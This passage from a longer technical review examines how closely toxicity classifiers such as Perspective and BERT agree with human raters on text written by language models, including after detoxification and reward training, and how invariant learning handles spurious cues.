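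Welbl and colleagues think that clearer instructions would make raters agree more with each other. That would raise the limit on how well a classifier can match their ratings, but it wouldn't necessarily help the classifier. If researchers decided that a neutral quotation of an insult is never toxic, raters could follow the rule at once, but a classifier that had learned to flag the insult would keep flagging it. The classifier could then agree with raters less often, even though the raters agreed more with each other.

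### Correlations within a score band

Welbl and colleagues also computed the Spearman correlation separately within each quarter of Perspective's scale. Most of the results look very poor, but low figures are partly built into the method. Imagine a perfect score, equal to the exact share of people who would object to a text, with texts spread evenly from 0 to 1. Three raters judge each text, and each objects with that probability. Over the whole scale the variance of the true share is 1/12, and the chance involved in asking only three people adds an average of 1/18. The correlation between score and average rating is therefore

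√[(1/12) / (1/12 + 1/18)] = √0.6 = 0.77

Within one quarter of the scale, the true shares vary much less (variance 1/192), but the chance variation stays about as large. The correlation therefore falls to about 0.36 in the two outer quarters and 0.25 in the two middle ones, even though the score is still perfect. The last row of the table gives these calculated values, and the other rows give the correlations for the unmodified model.

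| | 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After toxic prompts | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| After non-toxic prompts | 0.28 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Perfect score, three raters | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

After toxic prompts, Perspective's scores correlated with human ratings about as well as a perfect score would have, so those correlations are not evidence against it. After non-toxic prompts, the same was true in the lowest band, but in the other three bands the scores barely predicted which texts raters would find worse.

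These figures come from small samples. The sampling plan put about 45 texts in each of the two highest bands, split between toxic and non-toxic prompts, and a correlation from 45 texts has a sampling error of about 0.15. The −0.11 is therefore compatible with zero, and the 0.65, which must come from only some of those 45 texts, may be much too high. Still, chance alone is unlikely to have produced three near-zero values in a row where a perfect score would give 0.25 or more.

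A classifier can rank texts poorly within a band of scores and still be right about the band on average. In their website summary, Welbl and colleagues report that human ratings and Perspective scores agreed very well among high-scoring texts before they detoxified the model. A score above 0.75 on text from the unmodified model was thus a fair sign that raters would object, but the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 meant little.

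The researchers also split the continuations by length, into those under 50 words, 50 to 70, and 70 to 90. After toxic prompts, the correlation was low for the shortest group and higher for the longer ones. After non-toxic prompts, it hardly changed with length. A likely reason is that a short continuation gets much of its meaning from the prompt, which matters most when the prompt is toxic. The standard RealToxicityPrompts procedure stops at 20 tokens, or about 15 words. If the pattern continues at that length, Perspective agrees with people less well on the benchmark's texts than the overall correlation of 0.49 suggests.

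### Comparing groups of texts

Developers often want to know only which of two models is more toxic, and a mediocre classifier can answer that. If it flags a share f of harmless texts and a share r of toxic ones, and a share π of a model's texts is toxic, the share it flags is

f + (r − f) × π

If a classifier flags toxic texts more often than harmless ones, the share of a model's output that it flags rises with the share that is toxic. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of harmless texts and 65% of toxic ones. It will flag 17% of the output of a model that is toxic 20% of the time, and 11% for a model that is toxic 10% of the time. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to six, but the classifier still ranks the models correctly. The ranking can be wrong if the classifier flags harmless or toxic texts at different rates for the two models, as can happen once a developer has used a classifier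 to detoxify one of them.

The best-known comparison is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained on human preferences to follow instructions. They sampled prompts from RealToxicityPrompts evenly across the range of prompt toxicity. Three models with 175 billion parameters continued 1,729 of the prompts, with and without an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased. Perspective scored the continuations, and human labellers rated them from 0 (not at all toxic) to 2 (unambiguously toxic).

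InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 with the polite instruction and about equally toxic without it, according to both human ratings and Perspective. Across all 5,000 prompts, Perspective's average scores with the instruction were 0.196 for InstructGPT and 0.233 for GPT-3, so the human ratings confirmed a difference of less than 0.04 on Perspective's scale. Without the instruction, the averages were 0.234 and 0.231. Human raters also judged a third model, which OpenAI had trained only on examples written by people, to be the least toxic of all. Its Perspective average was the lowest without the instruction, at 0.211, but about the same as InstructGPT's with it, at 0.199.

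Ouyang and colleagues compared only averages, so their results do not show how often Perspective and the labellers disagreed about individual continuations. If Perspective made similar mistakes on each model's output, those mistakes would largely cancel out when the models were compared.

*DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steers GPT-2 with two helper models, one fine-tuned on toxic comments from a Jigsaw contest and the other on non-toxic ones. At each step, the method raises the probability of words that are more likely under the non-toxic helper than under the toxic one. Because Jigsaw's raters labelled those comments, a good Perspective score for the output would be weak evidence by itself. The researchers therefore took 120 non-toxic prompts and paired continuations from their method with continuations from plain GPT-2 and three rival detoxification methods, producing 960 pairs.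 Three crowd workers judged which continuation in each pair was less toxic.

The workers preferred the new method to every rival. They judged it less toxic than plain GPT-2 10% more often than they judged it more toxic. The improvement looks far larger when measured with Perspective, as the toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.128. But that metric depends on the worst of 25 continuations, whereas the workers compared single ones. If flags were independent, the two probabilities would correspond to about 2.9% and 0.5% of single continuations, and the workers' preference is not small compared with that difference of little more than two percentage points.

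The two figures measure different things, because a worker can prefer one harmless continuation to another. Welbl and colleagues object that such comparisons can emphasise minor changes to text that was already non-toxic. The safe conclusion from Liu and colleagues' study is that human ratings and Perspective scores matched on which model was less toxic.

The same conversion weakens one result of the DeepMind study. Welbl and colleagues had their unmodified model continue tweets in African-American English and in what they call White-aligned English. Perspective's toxicity probability was 0.72 for the first and 0.59 for the second, but raters found the two sets of continuations almost equally toxic, with averages of 0.11 and 0.10. The researchers take this as a warning against relying on automatic scores alone. But if flags were independent, the probabilities would correspond to about 5.0%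 and 3.5% of single continuations being flagged. Human ratings of 100 texts per dialect, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.02, could not have revealed a gap of 1.5 percentage points. Perspective may well be biased against continuations of African-American English, but these ratings are too few to show it.

### Replies from chatbots

A chatbot's reply is usually a complete message, so it may resemble a web comment more than a continuation does. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) tested several chatbots of the time, such as BlenderBot and DialoGPT. Three of the researchers labelled 950 sentences from the chatbots' replies and the messages that prompted them. Some of those messages were posts from 4chan and Reddit and others came from a language model, so the sample mixes human and generated text.

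The three raters agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 (a chance-corrected measure for several raters, close to Krippendorff's alpha). Against their majority verdict, Perspective had a precision of 0.53, a recall of 0.64 and an F1 score of 0.58, so nearly half of its flags were wrong and it missed more than a third of the toxic sentences. The reported figures imply that roughly a tenth of the sentences were toxic, which would put the false-positive rate at only about 6% despite the low precision.

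ToxicBert, Unitary's name for Detoxify's "original" model, did slightly worse, with an F1 of 0.52. It gave the same label as Perspective to 96% of the texts. A classifier for unsafe dialogue, by contrast, had much higher precision (0.78) than recall (0.27). The researchers considered Perspective accurate enough to compare rates of toxic replies.

A small check in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) was much more favourable to Perspective. Three people labelled 50 replies from models that take images as well as text, with ten replies from each fifth of Perspective's scale. When Perspective was added as a fourth rater with a threshold of 0.3, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.88. On a second set of replies, kappa was 0.86 for the three people alone and 0.72 with Perspective added.

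When human raters already agree closely, adding a classifier to the panel gives a kappa that overstates how well the classifier agrees with them. Four raters form six pairs, three of which consist only of people. If the panel's kappa is roughly the average over its pairs, then 0.72 for all six pairs and 0.86 for the human pairs imply an average of about 0.58 for the three pairs that include Perspective. The first set was also easier to classify than a typical mix because its texts were spread evenly over the scale, so many had extreme scores.

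Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025), in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, collected ratings of replies from newer models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their tool repeatedly rewrites a question and keeps the version whose reply gets the highest score from Perspective. They then showed 30 psychologists and psychotherapists 60 replies, some to the original questions and some to the final rewritten ones, with 15 people rating each half. On a scale from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic), replies to the original questions averaged 1.6 and replies to the rewritten ones averaged 4.5. Agreement between raters (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.42 for one half and 0.43 for the other.

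A search that follows Perspective scores can therefore find text that people consider very toxic. The study compares only replies from the two ends of such a search, which is the easiest test for a classifier. In Corbo and colleagues' preliminary runs, the search levelled off at an average score of about 0.35, even though they took the highest of six Perspective scores, such as those for insults and threats. If the sampled replies were typical, many that the clinicians rated near the top of the scale would have fallen below a threshold of 0.5. The survey asked how toxic each text seemed without defining "toxic", so some raters may have responded to dangerous content as well as rudeness.

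Definitions also differ among studies that do provide one. OpenAI's labellers used "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable text", which doesn't mention leaving a discussion. The rating instructions in *CausalDetox* (2026), for continuations of toxic prompts, list hate speech, slurs, threats, harassment and language that demeans people for their identity. The list is explicitly incomplete, but it omits plain rudeness. Raters who follow it closely will rate as non-toxic some rude continuations that a comment-trained classifier flags, so the classifier's precision will look lower than it would have under DeepMind's instructions.

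## Human ratings after a classifier has been used to detoxify the model

When a classifier is used to make a model less toxic, it influences which texts the model writes, so its scores may no longer mean what they did before. Welbl and colleagues tested this by giving raters text from the unmodified model and seven detoxified versions of it.

### Three ways to detoxify a model

The researchers' most basic method was to keep toxic text out of the training data. They scored the documents of C4 with Perspective, dropped every document above a cut-off, and trained a new model on the rest. Cut-offs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, even though only 0.6% had scored 0.5 or more. Filtering made the model worse in general. The model trained with the 0.05 cut-off predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

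Their second method filtered the output. The model writes a continuation, and the BERT classifier trained on Civil Comments scores it. If the score is below 0.01, the user gets that continuation. Otherwise the model tries again, making up to four attempts in total. If none scores below 0.01, the user gets the one with the lowest score.

The last method, PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), steers the model while it writes. A small classifier predicts whether the text will be toxic from the model's internal state, the numbers the model computes while choosing the next word. PPLM then adjusts those numbers to lower the predicted toxicity, with a penalty for moving far from the model's original word choices. The team trained the classifier on comments from Jigsaw's first Kaggle contest.

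All three methods thus depend on labels from Jigsaw's raters, so Perspective scores were bound to fall. Combining the strictest data filter, the output filter and steering lowered the unmodified model's toxicity probability from 0.16 to 0.00 without a prompt, from 0.44 to 0.01 after non-toxic prompts, and from 0.87 to 0.08 after toxic prompts.

### What the raters found

Human raters also judged the detoxified models less toxic. Their average rating fell along with the average Perspective score, and the two measures ranked the versions in nearly the same order. In a separate test with tweets as prompts, the strictest data filter lowered the average human rating from about 0.10 to between 0.02 and 0.04, though each figure comes from only 100 texts.

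Welbl and colleagues found that after strong detoxification, most of the highest-scoring continuations, those that Perspective scored above 0.75, were false positives that human raters judged non-toxic. The gap between Perspective's scores and the human ratings grew as the interventions became stronger and as the researchers combined them.

The correlations show a similar but less consistent pattern. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each classifier's scores and the human ratings. The last column gives Perspective's toxicity probability after toxic prompts, for texts of the length that raters read, as a rough measure of how much toxic text each version still wrote.

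| Version of the model | Perspective and raters | BERT and raters | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Steering | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Data filter at 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Data filter at 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Output filter | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Data filter at 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Data filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
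| All three methods | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

With the strictest data filter and the output filter together, Perspective's correlation with raters fell from 0.49 to 0.17. The sampling error is roughly 0.05 per figure, so the drop is too large to be due to chance. But the correlation was 0.59 with steering alone and 0.49 with all three methods, and any explanation of the drop must also account for these figures.

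### Why agreement falls as the output improves

The most likely explanation is that detoxification mainly removes toxic texts that the classifier scores highly. It has less effect on harmless texts that score high by mistake and on toxic texts that score low. The texts that still score high are then mostly harmless, even if the classifier is no worse than before.

In an invented example, a model writes 10,000 texts, of which 200 are toxic, and a classifier gives a high score to 150 of the toxic texts and to 50 harmless ones. Detoxification then replaces nearly all of the 150 with harmless, low-scoring text, but it replaces only 10 of the 50 toxic texts the classifier missed and 10 of the 50 harmless texts it scored high.

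| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, high score | 150 | 8 |
| Harmless, high score | 50 | 40 |
| Toxic, low score | 50 | 40 |
| Harmless, low score | 9,750 | 9,912 |

The number of toxic texts and the number of high scores both drop from 200 to 48. Precision and recall both fall from 75% to 17%, although comparing only the totals would suggest that the classifier had measured the improvement perfectly. Raters can therefore confirm that a method works while disagreeing with most of the remaining high scores.

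Part of this happens because precision falls when toxic texts become rare, whatever made them rare. Selecting texts with a classifier also lowers its recall, because the toxic texts that remain are disproportionately those it misses.

Even on text written by people, participants in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* agreed with Perspective less as its scores rose. Non-toxic comments outnumbered toxic ones in every score band except the highest, where they were about equal in number. If detoxification removed most of the toxic comments from such a collection, nearly all the comments that still scored high would be non-toxic.

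A model trained only on documents scoring below 0.05 still writes passages that score above 0.75, possibly because Perspective scored whole documents for the filter but short continuations for the evaluation. A long, mild article can contain a sentence that scores high on its own.

### Testing the explanation

If selection is responsible, agreement should fall most where detoxification removed the most toxic text. The steering result fits this. Steering alone barely reduced Perspective's toxicity probability after toxic prompts, from 0.86 to 0.80, so plenty of the high-scoring text was still toxic and raters could agree with its scores. The rise in correlation from 0.49 to 0.59 is small enough to be partly chance. Across the other versions, the correlation falls unevenly as the toxicity probability falls, except in the last row.

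That row, with all three methods, is harder to interpret because so few high-scoring texts were left to rate. The sampling plan called for about 45 texts scoring above 0.75, but the researchers found only three. Perspective and the raters had come to disagree on texts in that range, so the 0.49 mainly describes their agreement on the rest of the scale. Three texts are too few to show whether combining the methods restored Perspective's accuracy on high scores.

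Selection should also lower the correlations most at the top of the scale. Welbl and colleagues computed correlations within each band for the model with the strictest data filter. From the lowest band to the highest, they were 0.59, 0.35, 0.32 and 0.13 after toxic prompts, and 0.38, 0.46, 0.14 and −0.33 after non-toxic prompts. In the two lowest bands, these correlations were at least as high as the unmodified model's. In the top band, they were lower than the unmodified model's, which were 0.65 after toxic prompts and −0.11 after non-toxic ones. Each correlation is based on few texts, so the true correlation behind the −0.33 may well be zero, but the overall pattern is as expected.

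The results only partly support the expectation that a classifier's correlation with human ratings falls more when that classifier did the filtering. When Perspective filtered the data at the 0.05 cut-off, its correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.30, while BERT's fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. But when BERT filtered the outputs, its correlation stayed about the same, at 0.62, while Perspective's fell to 0.35.

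The design of the output filter may explain this. The filter stops after four attempts, so a continuation has a BERT score above 0.01 only if all four failed. That mostly happens when the prompt repeatedly leads the model to write something toxic, and then BERT's score is still good evidence. But a Perspective score above 0.75 on a text that passed the filter means that the two classifiers disagree, and raters apparently agreed with BERT more often. The sample also favoured BERT, because Welbl and colleagues added extra texts with high Perspective scores, which collected many of Perspective's mistakes, and did not oversample BERT's mistakes in the same way.

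With both filters applied, BERT's correlation also fell, from 0.59 to 0.43. That is half of Perspective's drop, but it means the problem isn't limited to Perspective.

The sampling method may instead explain some of the decline. The researchers sampled texts in bands based on the combined score of the prompt and continuation, so the upper bands for a detoxified model may have contained mostly harmless continuations of toxic prompts. If the continuations' own scores then covered a narrower range, the correlation would fall even if Perspective's mistakes stayed the same. But this cannot explain the false positives above 0.75, because there the researchers used the score of the continuation alone.

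### Averages that agree

The strongest evidence in favour of Perspective after detoxification comes from *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022). The team, mostly at NVIDIA, fine-tuned models of 126 million to 530 billion parameters on text that Perspective had scored as non-toxic. Some of this text came from the web, and the rest was the lowest-scoring half of text the models wrote themselves. The team also tested DEXPERTS, the steering method of Liu and colleagues.

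For each of 19 models, the researchers took 300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generated 25 continuations per prompt and kept the one with the highest Perspective score. Five crowd workers rated each of the 5,700 texts, following instructions adapted from DeepMind's. Across the 19 models, the average human rating and the average Perspective score had a Pearson correlation of 0.97. (Pearson correlation measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line.) The correlation is still about 0.93 without the two versions that used DEXPERTS, which scored far below the others.

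The paper's first version lists the averages for every model. The average human rating was always lower than the average Perspective score, and it also fell less. With fine-tuning and DEXPERTS combined, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 0.57 to 0.27 on Perspective and from 0.44 to 0.25 in human ratings. A straight line fitted to all 19 pairs of averages has a slope of 0.59, so a fall of 0.10 in the Perspective average went with a fall of about 0.06 in the human one. Perspective's scores put the models in the right order but overstated how much they improved.

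The invented example shows that these results are compatible with selection. The shrinking gap between the two averages may even be a sign of selection, because toxic texts that score low keep the human average up while the Perspective average falls. Crowd workers who call a steady share of harmless text toxic would produce the same effect. Wang and colleagues' methods also left more toxic text than DeepMind's did. Their most thoroughly detoxified model still had a toxicity probability of 0.14 over all prompts, while DeepMind's had 0.01 after non-toxic prompts and 0.08 after toxic ones.

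Wang and colleagues report only the averages for each model, but their five ratings for each of 5,700 texts would be enough to check how often Perspective was right about individual texts and whether this changed with detoxification.

### Raters and a model trained on the score

The studies so far used a classifier to pick training text, reject output or steer the writing. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) instead trained GPT-2 with Perspective's score as the reward. They had the model continue 85,000 prompts, sorted the continuations by score into five equal groups, and marked each one with its group. The model then learned to write the kind of text that goes with each marker, under a penalty for drifting too far from the original GPT-2. They repeated this cycle many times. In use, the model always gets the marker of the least toxic group.

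On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.035. Crowd workers then compared pairs of continuations, one from the detoxified model and one from a rival, and chose the one that was less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The figures below are for prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In the remaining pairs, the workers saw no difference.

| Rival | Its toxicity probability | Quark less toxic | Rival less toxic |
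|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 21% | 7% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on non-toxic web text | 0.360 | 12% | 12% |
| DEXPERTS | 0.128 | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-2 trained on the same reward with PPO, a standard algorithm | 0.044 | 12% | 12% |

Raters clearly preferred Quark's text to plain GPT-2's, so training on the score reduced toxicity as people judge it. The tie with the fine-tuned GPT-2 is more surprising, because that model's toxicity probability, as measured by Perspective, was ten times as high as Quark's. But on a second set of prompts, for writing stories, raters favoured Quark over the fine-tuned GPT-2 by 16% to 10%.

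The tenfold difference could be real even though the human ratings tied. If flags were independent, the two probabilities would correspond to about 1.8% and 0.14% of single continuations. The workers judged at most 200 pairs per rival on each set of prompts, so the difference between the two percentages in a table row has a standard error of at least 3.5 points, which is too large to detect a gap of less than two points. Even if people agreed with Perspective on every text, a reliable test would need ratings of more than 500 texts from each model. As models improve, confirming each further gain takes more human ratings, and the scores that might replace those ratings become less trustworthy.

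*Whispering Experts* also used pairwise ratings, for a method that dampens the neurons most active on toxic text. Five annotators from a pool of 108 judged each pair of continuations, with 100 prompts for each of seven models. For Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, annotators found the detoxified continuation less toxic in 37% of pairs and the original less toxic in 12%. Like the comparison with plain GPT-2, this confirms a large improvement but doesn't show whether the classifier was right about the texts that still scored high.

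### What this means for training on scores

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits Perspective's biases and limitations. This problem probably grows during training. At the start, most high-scoring texts are toxic, so training against them does what the developer wants. As toxic texts become rarer, texts that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic make up a growing share of what the developer trains against.

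In policy-gradient training, each step raises or lowers the probability of a text in proportion to how far its reward is from the average. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) uses a reward of 1 minus the Perspective score, and *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2024) bases its reward on scores from Perspective and a classifier associated with ToxiGen. Suppose the average score has fallen to 0.05. A text with a score of 0.04 then hardly affects the model, while a text with a score of 0.90 gets 85 times as much weight in the update. In the invented example after detoxification, 40 of the 48 texts with high scores are harmless, so five out of six of the largest updates would wrongly lower the probability of a harmless text.

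Some newer methods concentrate on the worst-scoring outputs deliberately. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that training on the average reward lets many safe outputs make up for a few terrible ones. They train instead on conditional value at risk, a measure from finance:

CVaR_α(R) = average of R over the worst share α of outputs

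Here R is the reward, α is the fraction of outputs treated as the worst (for example, 0.1 for the worst tenth), and q is the reward cut-off for that fraction. Outputs above q have no direct effect on the training step. Those below it count in proportion to q − R, so the text with the lowest reward has the most influence.

Focusing on the worst outputs makes sense if the scores are right, since rare and severe outputs do the most harm. But Chaudhary and colleagues measure toxicity with Unitary's ToxicBert, a comment-trained classifier, and DeepMind's raters disagreed with Perspective most about the worst-scoring outputs of a detoxified model. Chaudhary and colleagues also start from a model they have already fine-tuned on non-toxic text and shift to the worst outputs only gradually, by which time many of the toxic ones have probably gone. Their use of toxic prompts counteracts this by keeping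 real toxicity common enough for the scores to be informative.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model whose user can choose the share α when running it, with smaller values for uses such as medical advice, where even rare harmful output may be unacceptable. The paper's guarantees concern the reward. If the reward came from a comment-trained classifier, a smaller α could focus training more narrowly on that classifier's mistakes, and the most cautious setting would then agree least with what people find toxic.

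Training on a classifier's mistakes is more likely to stop a model writing harmless text that happens to score high, including text about minority groups, than to make it more toxic, while toxic text with low scores goes unpenalised. Over-optimising for a low toxicity score can also make the writing poorer. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the best-scoring fifth of texts, the toxicity probability fell further, from 0.035 to 0.014, but a measure of variety in wording dropped from about 0.8 to 0.43.

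A developer could correct for the mismatch by having people rate a sample of outputs and adjusting the cut-off based on their ratings. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) covers cases where human and machine scores diverge among the worst outputs. One of its tests scores replies from LLaMA 2 7B with two versions of Detoxify. The "original" model stands in for the human raters, and a copy fine-tuned on a biased sample of toxic texts serves as the machine. The copy's scores were mostly low, so they did diverge from the original's. But because the two began as the same classifier, they probably share many false positives, the mistakes that matter most after detoxification. Only human ratings of the highest-scoring replies could reveal those.

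## Experiments that create the shift on purpose

The rating studies used generated text without altering it, so they can show that a classifier and people disagree, but not why. Zheng and colleagues first planted misleading clues in web comments, so they knew exactly what had changed. Then they had GPT-3 write text from prompts they chose and paid people to label it.

### A planted clue

The ordinary classifier in these experiments is BERT, fine-tuned on Civil Comments. Zheng and colleagues first took 50,000 comments, balanced the toxic and non-toxic ones, and deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels. Someone who judged every comment correctly would therefore match only about 75% of the labels. They then put a special token in front of each comment, with one version for "toxic" and another for "non-toxic". In one half of the training data the token matched the label 90% of the time, and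 in the other half 99%. (The correlations they report imply slightly lower figures, 86% and 94%, but the token is still a better clue than the text.)

Ordinary training minimizes only average loss, so the classifier learns to follow the token. If it follows nothing else, its accuracy on a test set equals the share of test comments whose token matches the label. That is about 95% on data like the training data, 50% if the token is random, and 10% if the token is right one time in ten. On a balanced test, accuracy therefore falls below chance only when the token is wrong more often than it is right.

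Zheng and colleagues tested their classifiers at many strengths of the link between the token and the label, including reversed links. All the classifiers got worse as the link moved away from what it had been in training.

### Grammar as a false signal

The next experiment is based on their example of a forum with ungrammatical trolls. They asked GPT-3 to rewrite the toxic training comments and the non-toxic test comments with added grammatical mistakes. According to a grammar checker, toxic training comments had 6.1 errors on average and non-toxic ones had 1.8. In the test data, toxic comments averaged 1.6 errors and non-toxic ones 6.4.

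The ordinary classifier had an accuracy of 0.06 and an F1 score of 0.05 on the test data. Reversing every prediction would have given an accuracy of 0.94, so the classifier was separating the comments almost perfectly by whether GPT-3 had rewritten them, rather than by toxicity. It also assigned high confidence to its wrong predictions, with an expected calibration error of 0.68. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, and zero is ideal.

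The number of errors alone can't explain such a clean reversal. The counts vary widely, with standard deviations of 6.7 for the rewritten toxic comments and 2.5 for the untouched ones. If the counts follow a geometric distribution, which roughly fits these figures, the best cut-off would tell the two groups apart only about 69% of the time. BERT probably also used other traces of the rewriting, such as errors per word or the particular mistakes GPT-3 tends to make.

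### How invariant learning works

Zheng and colleagues tried to prevent such failures with invariant learning, which trains a classifier to rely only on clues that work equally well everywhere. It takes four steps:

1. Split the training data into groups, called environments, in which a misleading clue is likely to be reliable to different degrees.
2. Compute the classifier's loss separately in each environment.
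3. Add a penalty that grows when the classifier does better in some environments than in others.
4. Choose how much weight the penalty gets.

In the version they used for the planted clues, called V-REx, the training process minimises

R₁(θ) + … + R_m(θ) + β × Var(R₁(θ), …, R_m(θ))

where R_e is the loss in environment e, Var is the variance of the losses, and β is the weight of the penalty. With β at zero this is ordinary training.

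The token experiment shows how the weight matters. The losses below are for two classifiers, one that uses only the token and one that uses only the text and predicts 75% of the labels correctly. Each gives the probabilities that best fit the training data as a whole.

| | Loss where the token is 90% right | Loss where the token is 99% right | Sum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the token | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.016 |
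| Reads the text | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 0 |

Following the token is much better without a penalty, and it still is with β at 10, since the penalty adds only 0.16. Reading the text becomes better once β exceeds about 43. A real network can mix the two strategies, so it will shift gradually from one to the other, but the calculation shows why a small penalty may have no effect.

It also shows a drawback of the text reader, which does worse on data like the training data. Zheng and colleagues found that a heavier penalty helped when the test data differed a lot from the training data and made little difference otherwise.

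On the grammar data, the gain was small. One group of comments had more errors than the median, and the other had fewer. Raising β from 10 to 100 increased accuracy from 0.09 to 0.16 and F1 from 0.10 to 0.21, so even the best classifier was wrong on about five comments out of six. A random split, which should not help, gave an accuracy of 0.08.

The data split may be to blame. GPT-3 had rewritten every toxic comment in the training data and none of the others, so traces of its rewriting predicted toxicity equally well among comments with many errors and those with few. The penalty therefore had no difference between the two groups to act on.

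Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested the need for such a difference more systematically on book reviews, news articles and film plots. They planted or selected for a misleading clue, made it more reliable in one training environment than in the other, and reversed it in the test data. In three of nine set-ups, ordinary training gave accuracies of 12% to 21%, well below chance. Invariant training did better in all nine, by 7 to 58 percentage points, but lost 2 to 12 points on data like the training data. Its advantage tended to grow with the difference between the two environments, and the method needs some difference to work.

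Planted tokens have no meaning, unlike the insults that a toxicity classifier may rely on too much. In a test closer to that case, Grunenwald and colleagues added the names of film actors to reviews, with one name appearing mostly in positive reviews and another mostly in negative ones. A heavy penalty almost stopped the names from affecting the classifier, but its accuracy on unmodified reviews dropped from 76% to 72%. A toxicity classifier would probably face a similar trade-off, because "idiot" is real evidence of toxicity but is misleading when someone is only quoting it. However, Grunenwald and colleagues trained only the last layer of their classifier, and one trained in full may behave differently.

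### Text from GPT-3

The planted clues isolate a cause because the comments and the classifier stay the same and only the clue changes. But the clues are far more extreme than most real differences. To test actual generated text, Zheng and colleagues collected two sets from GPT-3.

They generated five continuations for each of 200 prompts, 50 from each quarter of the RealToxicityPrompts toxicity scale, for a total of 1,000 texts. All the prompts came from the benchmark's "challenging" subset, which leads many models to write something toxic. They produced the invented statements by asking GPT-3 what a person with a given job said in a heated conversation. They combined 25 professions, four topics (relationships, politics, sports and religion) and two tones ("controversial" and "hateful, offensive, and aggressive"), and generated five statements for each of the 200 combinations, for another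 1,000 texts.

The budget covered labels for only a random half of each set, which should leave 500 texts, although an appendix to the paper gives 1,000. Three crowd workers rated each text using definitions taken from Perspective, and the majority rating became the label.

Cohen's kappa between Perspective and these labels was 0.36 for the continuations and 0.15 for the invented statements. With 500 texts, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.05, which is too small to explain the gap. The raters agreed with each other much more about the invented statements (Krippendorff's alpha 0.72) than about the continuations (0.36), so vague human judgements don't explain it either. By the same rough formulas that apply to DeepMind's ratings, a fourth human rater would have had a correlation of about 0.48 with the other three on the continuations and 0.80 on the statements. Perspective therefore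 did nearly as well as a human rater on the continuations but much worse on the statements.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the continuations suited Perspective better because the prompts came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Perspective was built for online forums. The result is more surprising because they told the people who rated the statements to imagine each one as an online comment. That instruction probably had little effect on the ratings, since raters in the validation study for *ToxiGen* gave machine-written statements about minority groups similar harm scores whether they imagined a human or an AI as the author.

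The paper prints ten texts from each set with their scores, and these suggest two different problems. Raters called five of the ten invented statements toxic, among them a librarian's remark that someone's beliefs are "misguided and harmful to society". Perspective scored all five below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed them all. But four of the five scored higher than any of the non-toxic statements, and a threshold of 0.29 would have sorted nine of the ten correctly. No threshold would have sorted more than six of the ten continuations correctly. Two harmless continuations that quote an insult or a swear word scored 0.60 and 0.64, while two that raters found toxic scored 0.14 and 0.05.

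Ten texts are only an illustration, but if the invented statements are mostly like the ones here, much of the disagreement behind the kappa of 0.15 comes from a threshold that is too high for polite hostility. A few hundred human labels would then be enough to choose a better one. A new threshold would not help much with the continuations.

### A classifier trained on Civil Comments

Zheng and colleagues also trained their own classifier, which let them control its training data. They fine-tuned BERT on 80% of a 28,000-comment subset of Civil Comments and compared its output with the human labels.

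| | Continuations | Invented statements |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Average loss | 0.64 | 0.99 |

A classifier that gave every text a probability of 50% would have an average loss of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). BERT's loss was barely lower than that on the continuations and considerably higher on the invented statements.

The F1 score of 0.16 is also lower than a program would get by flagging every text. Such a program has an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of toxic texts, and this exceeds 0.16 when more than 9% of the texts are toxic. The real share was almost certainly higher, because half of the prompts explicitly requested hateful and aggressive statements. Polite hostility probably caused the low score here too. If all of BERT's flags were correct, an F1 of 0.16 would mean that it caught only about 9% of the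 toxic statements.

Zheng and colleagues set aside a tenth of their Civil Comments for testing, about 2,800, but do not report how BERT did on them. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier did much worse on one kind of generated text than on another, but not how much accuracy it lost in moving from comments to generated text. Even a published F1 on the comments would have been hard to compare with the scores on generated text unless the comments had a similar share of toxic texts.

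Differences between the two sets other than their prompts could also have contributed to the gap between 0.54 and 0.16. An older version of GPT-3, text-davinci-001, wrote the continuations, and the newer text-davinci-003 wrote the invented statements. Raters saw the prompt along with each continuation but judged the statements alone. The share of toxic texts probably differed as well.

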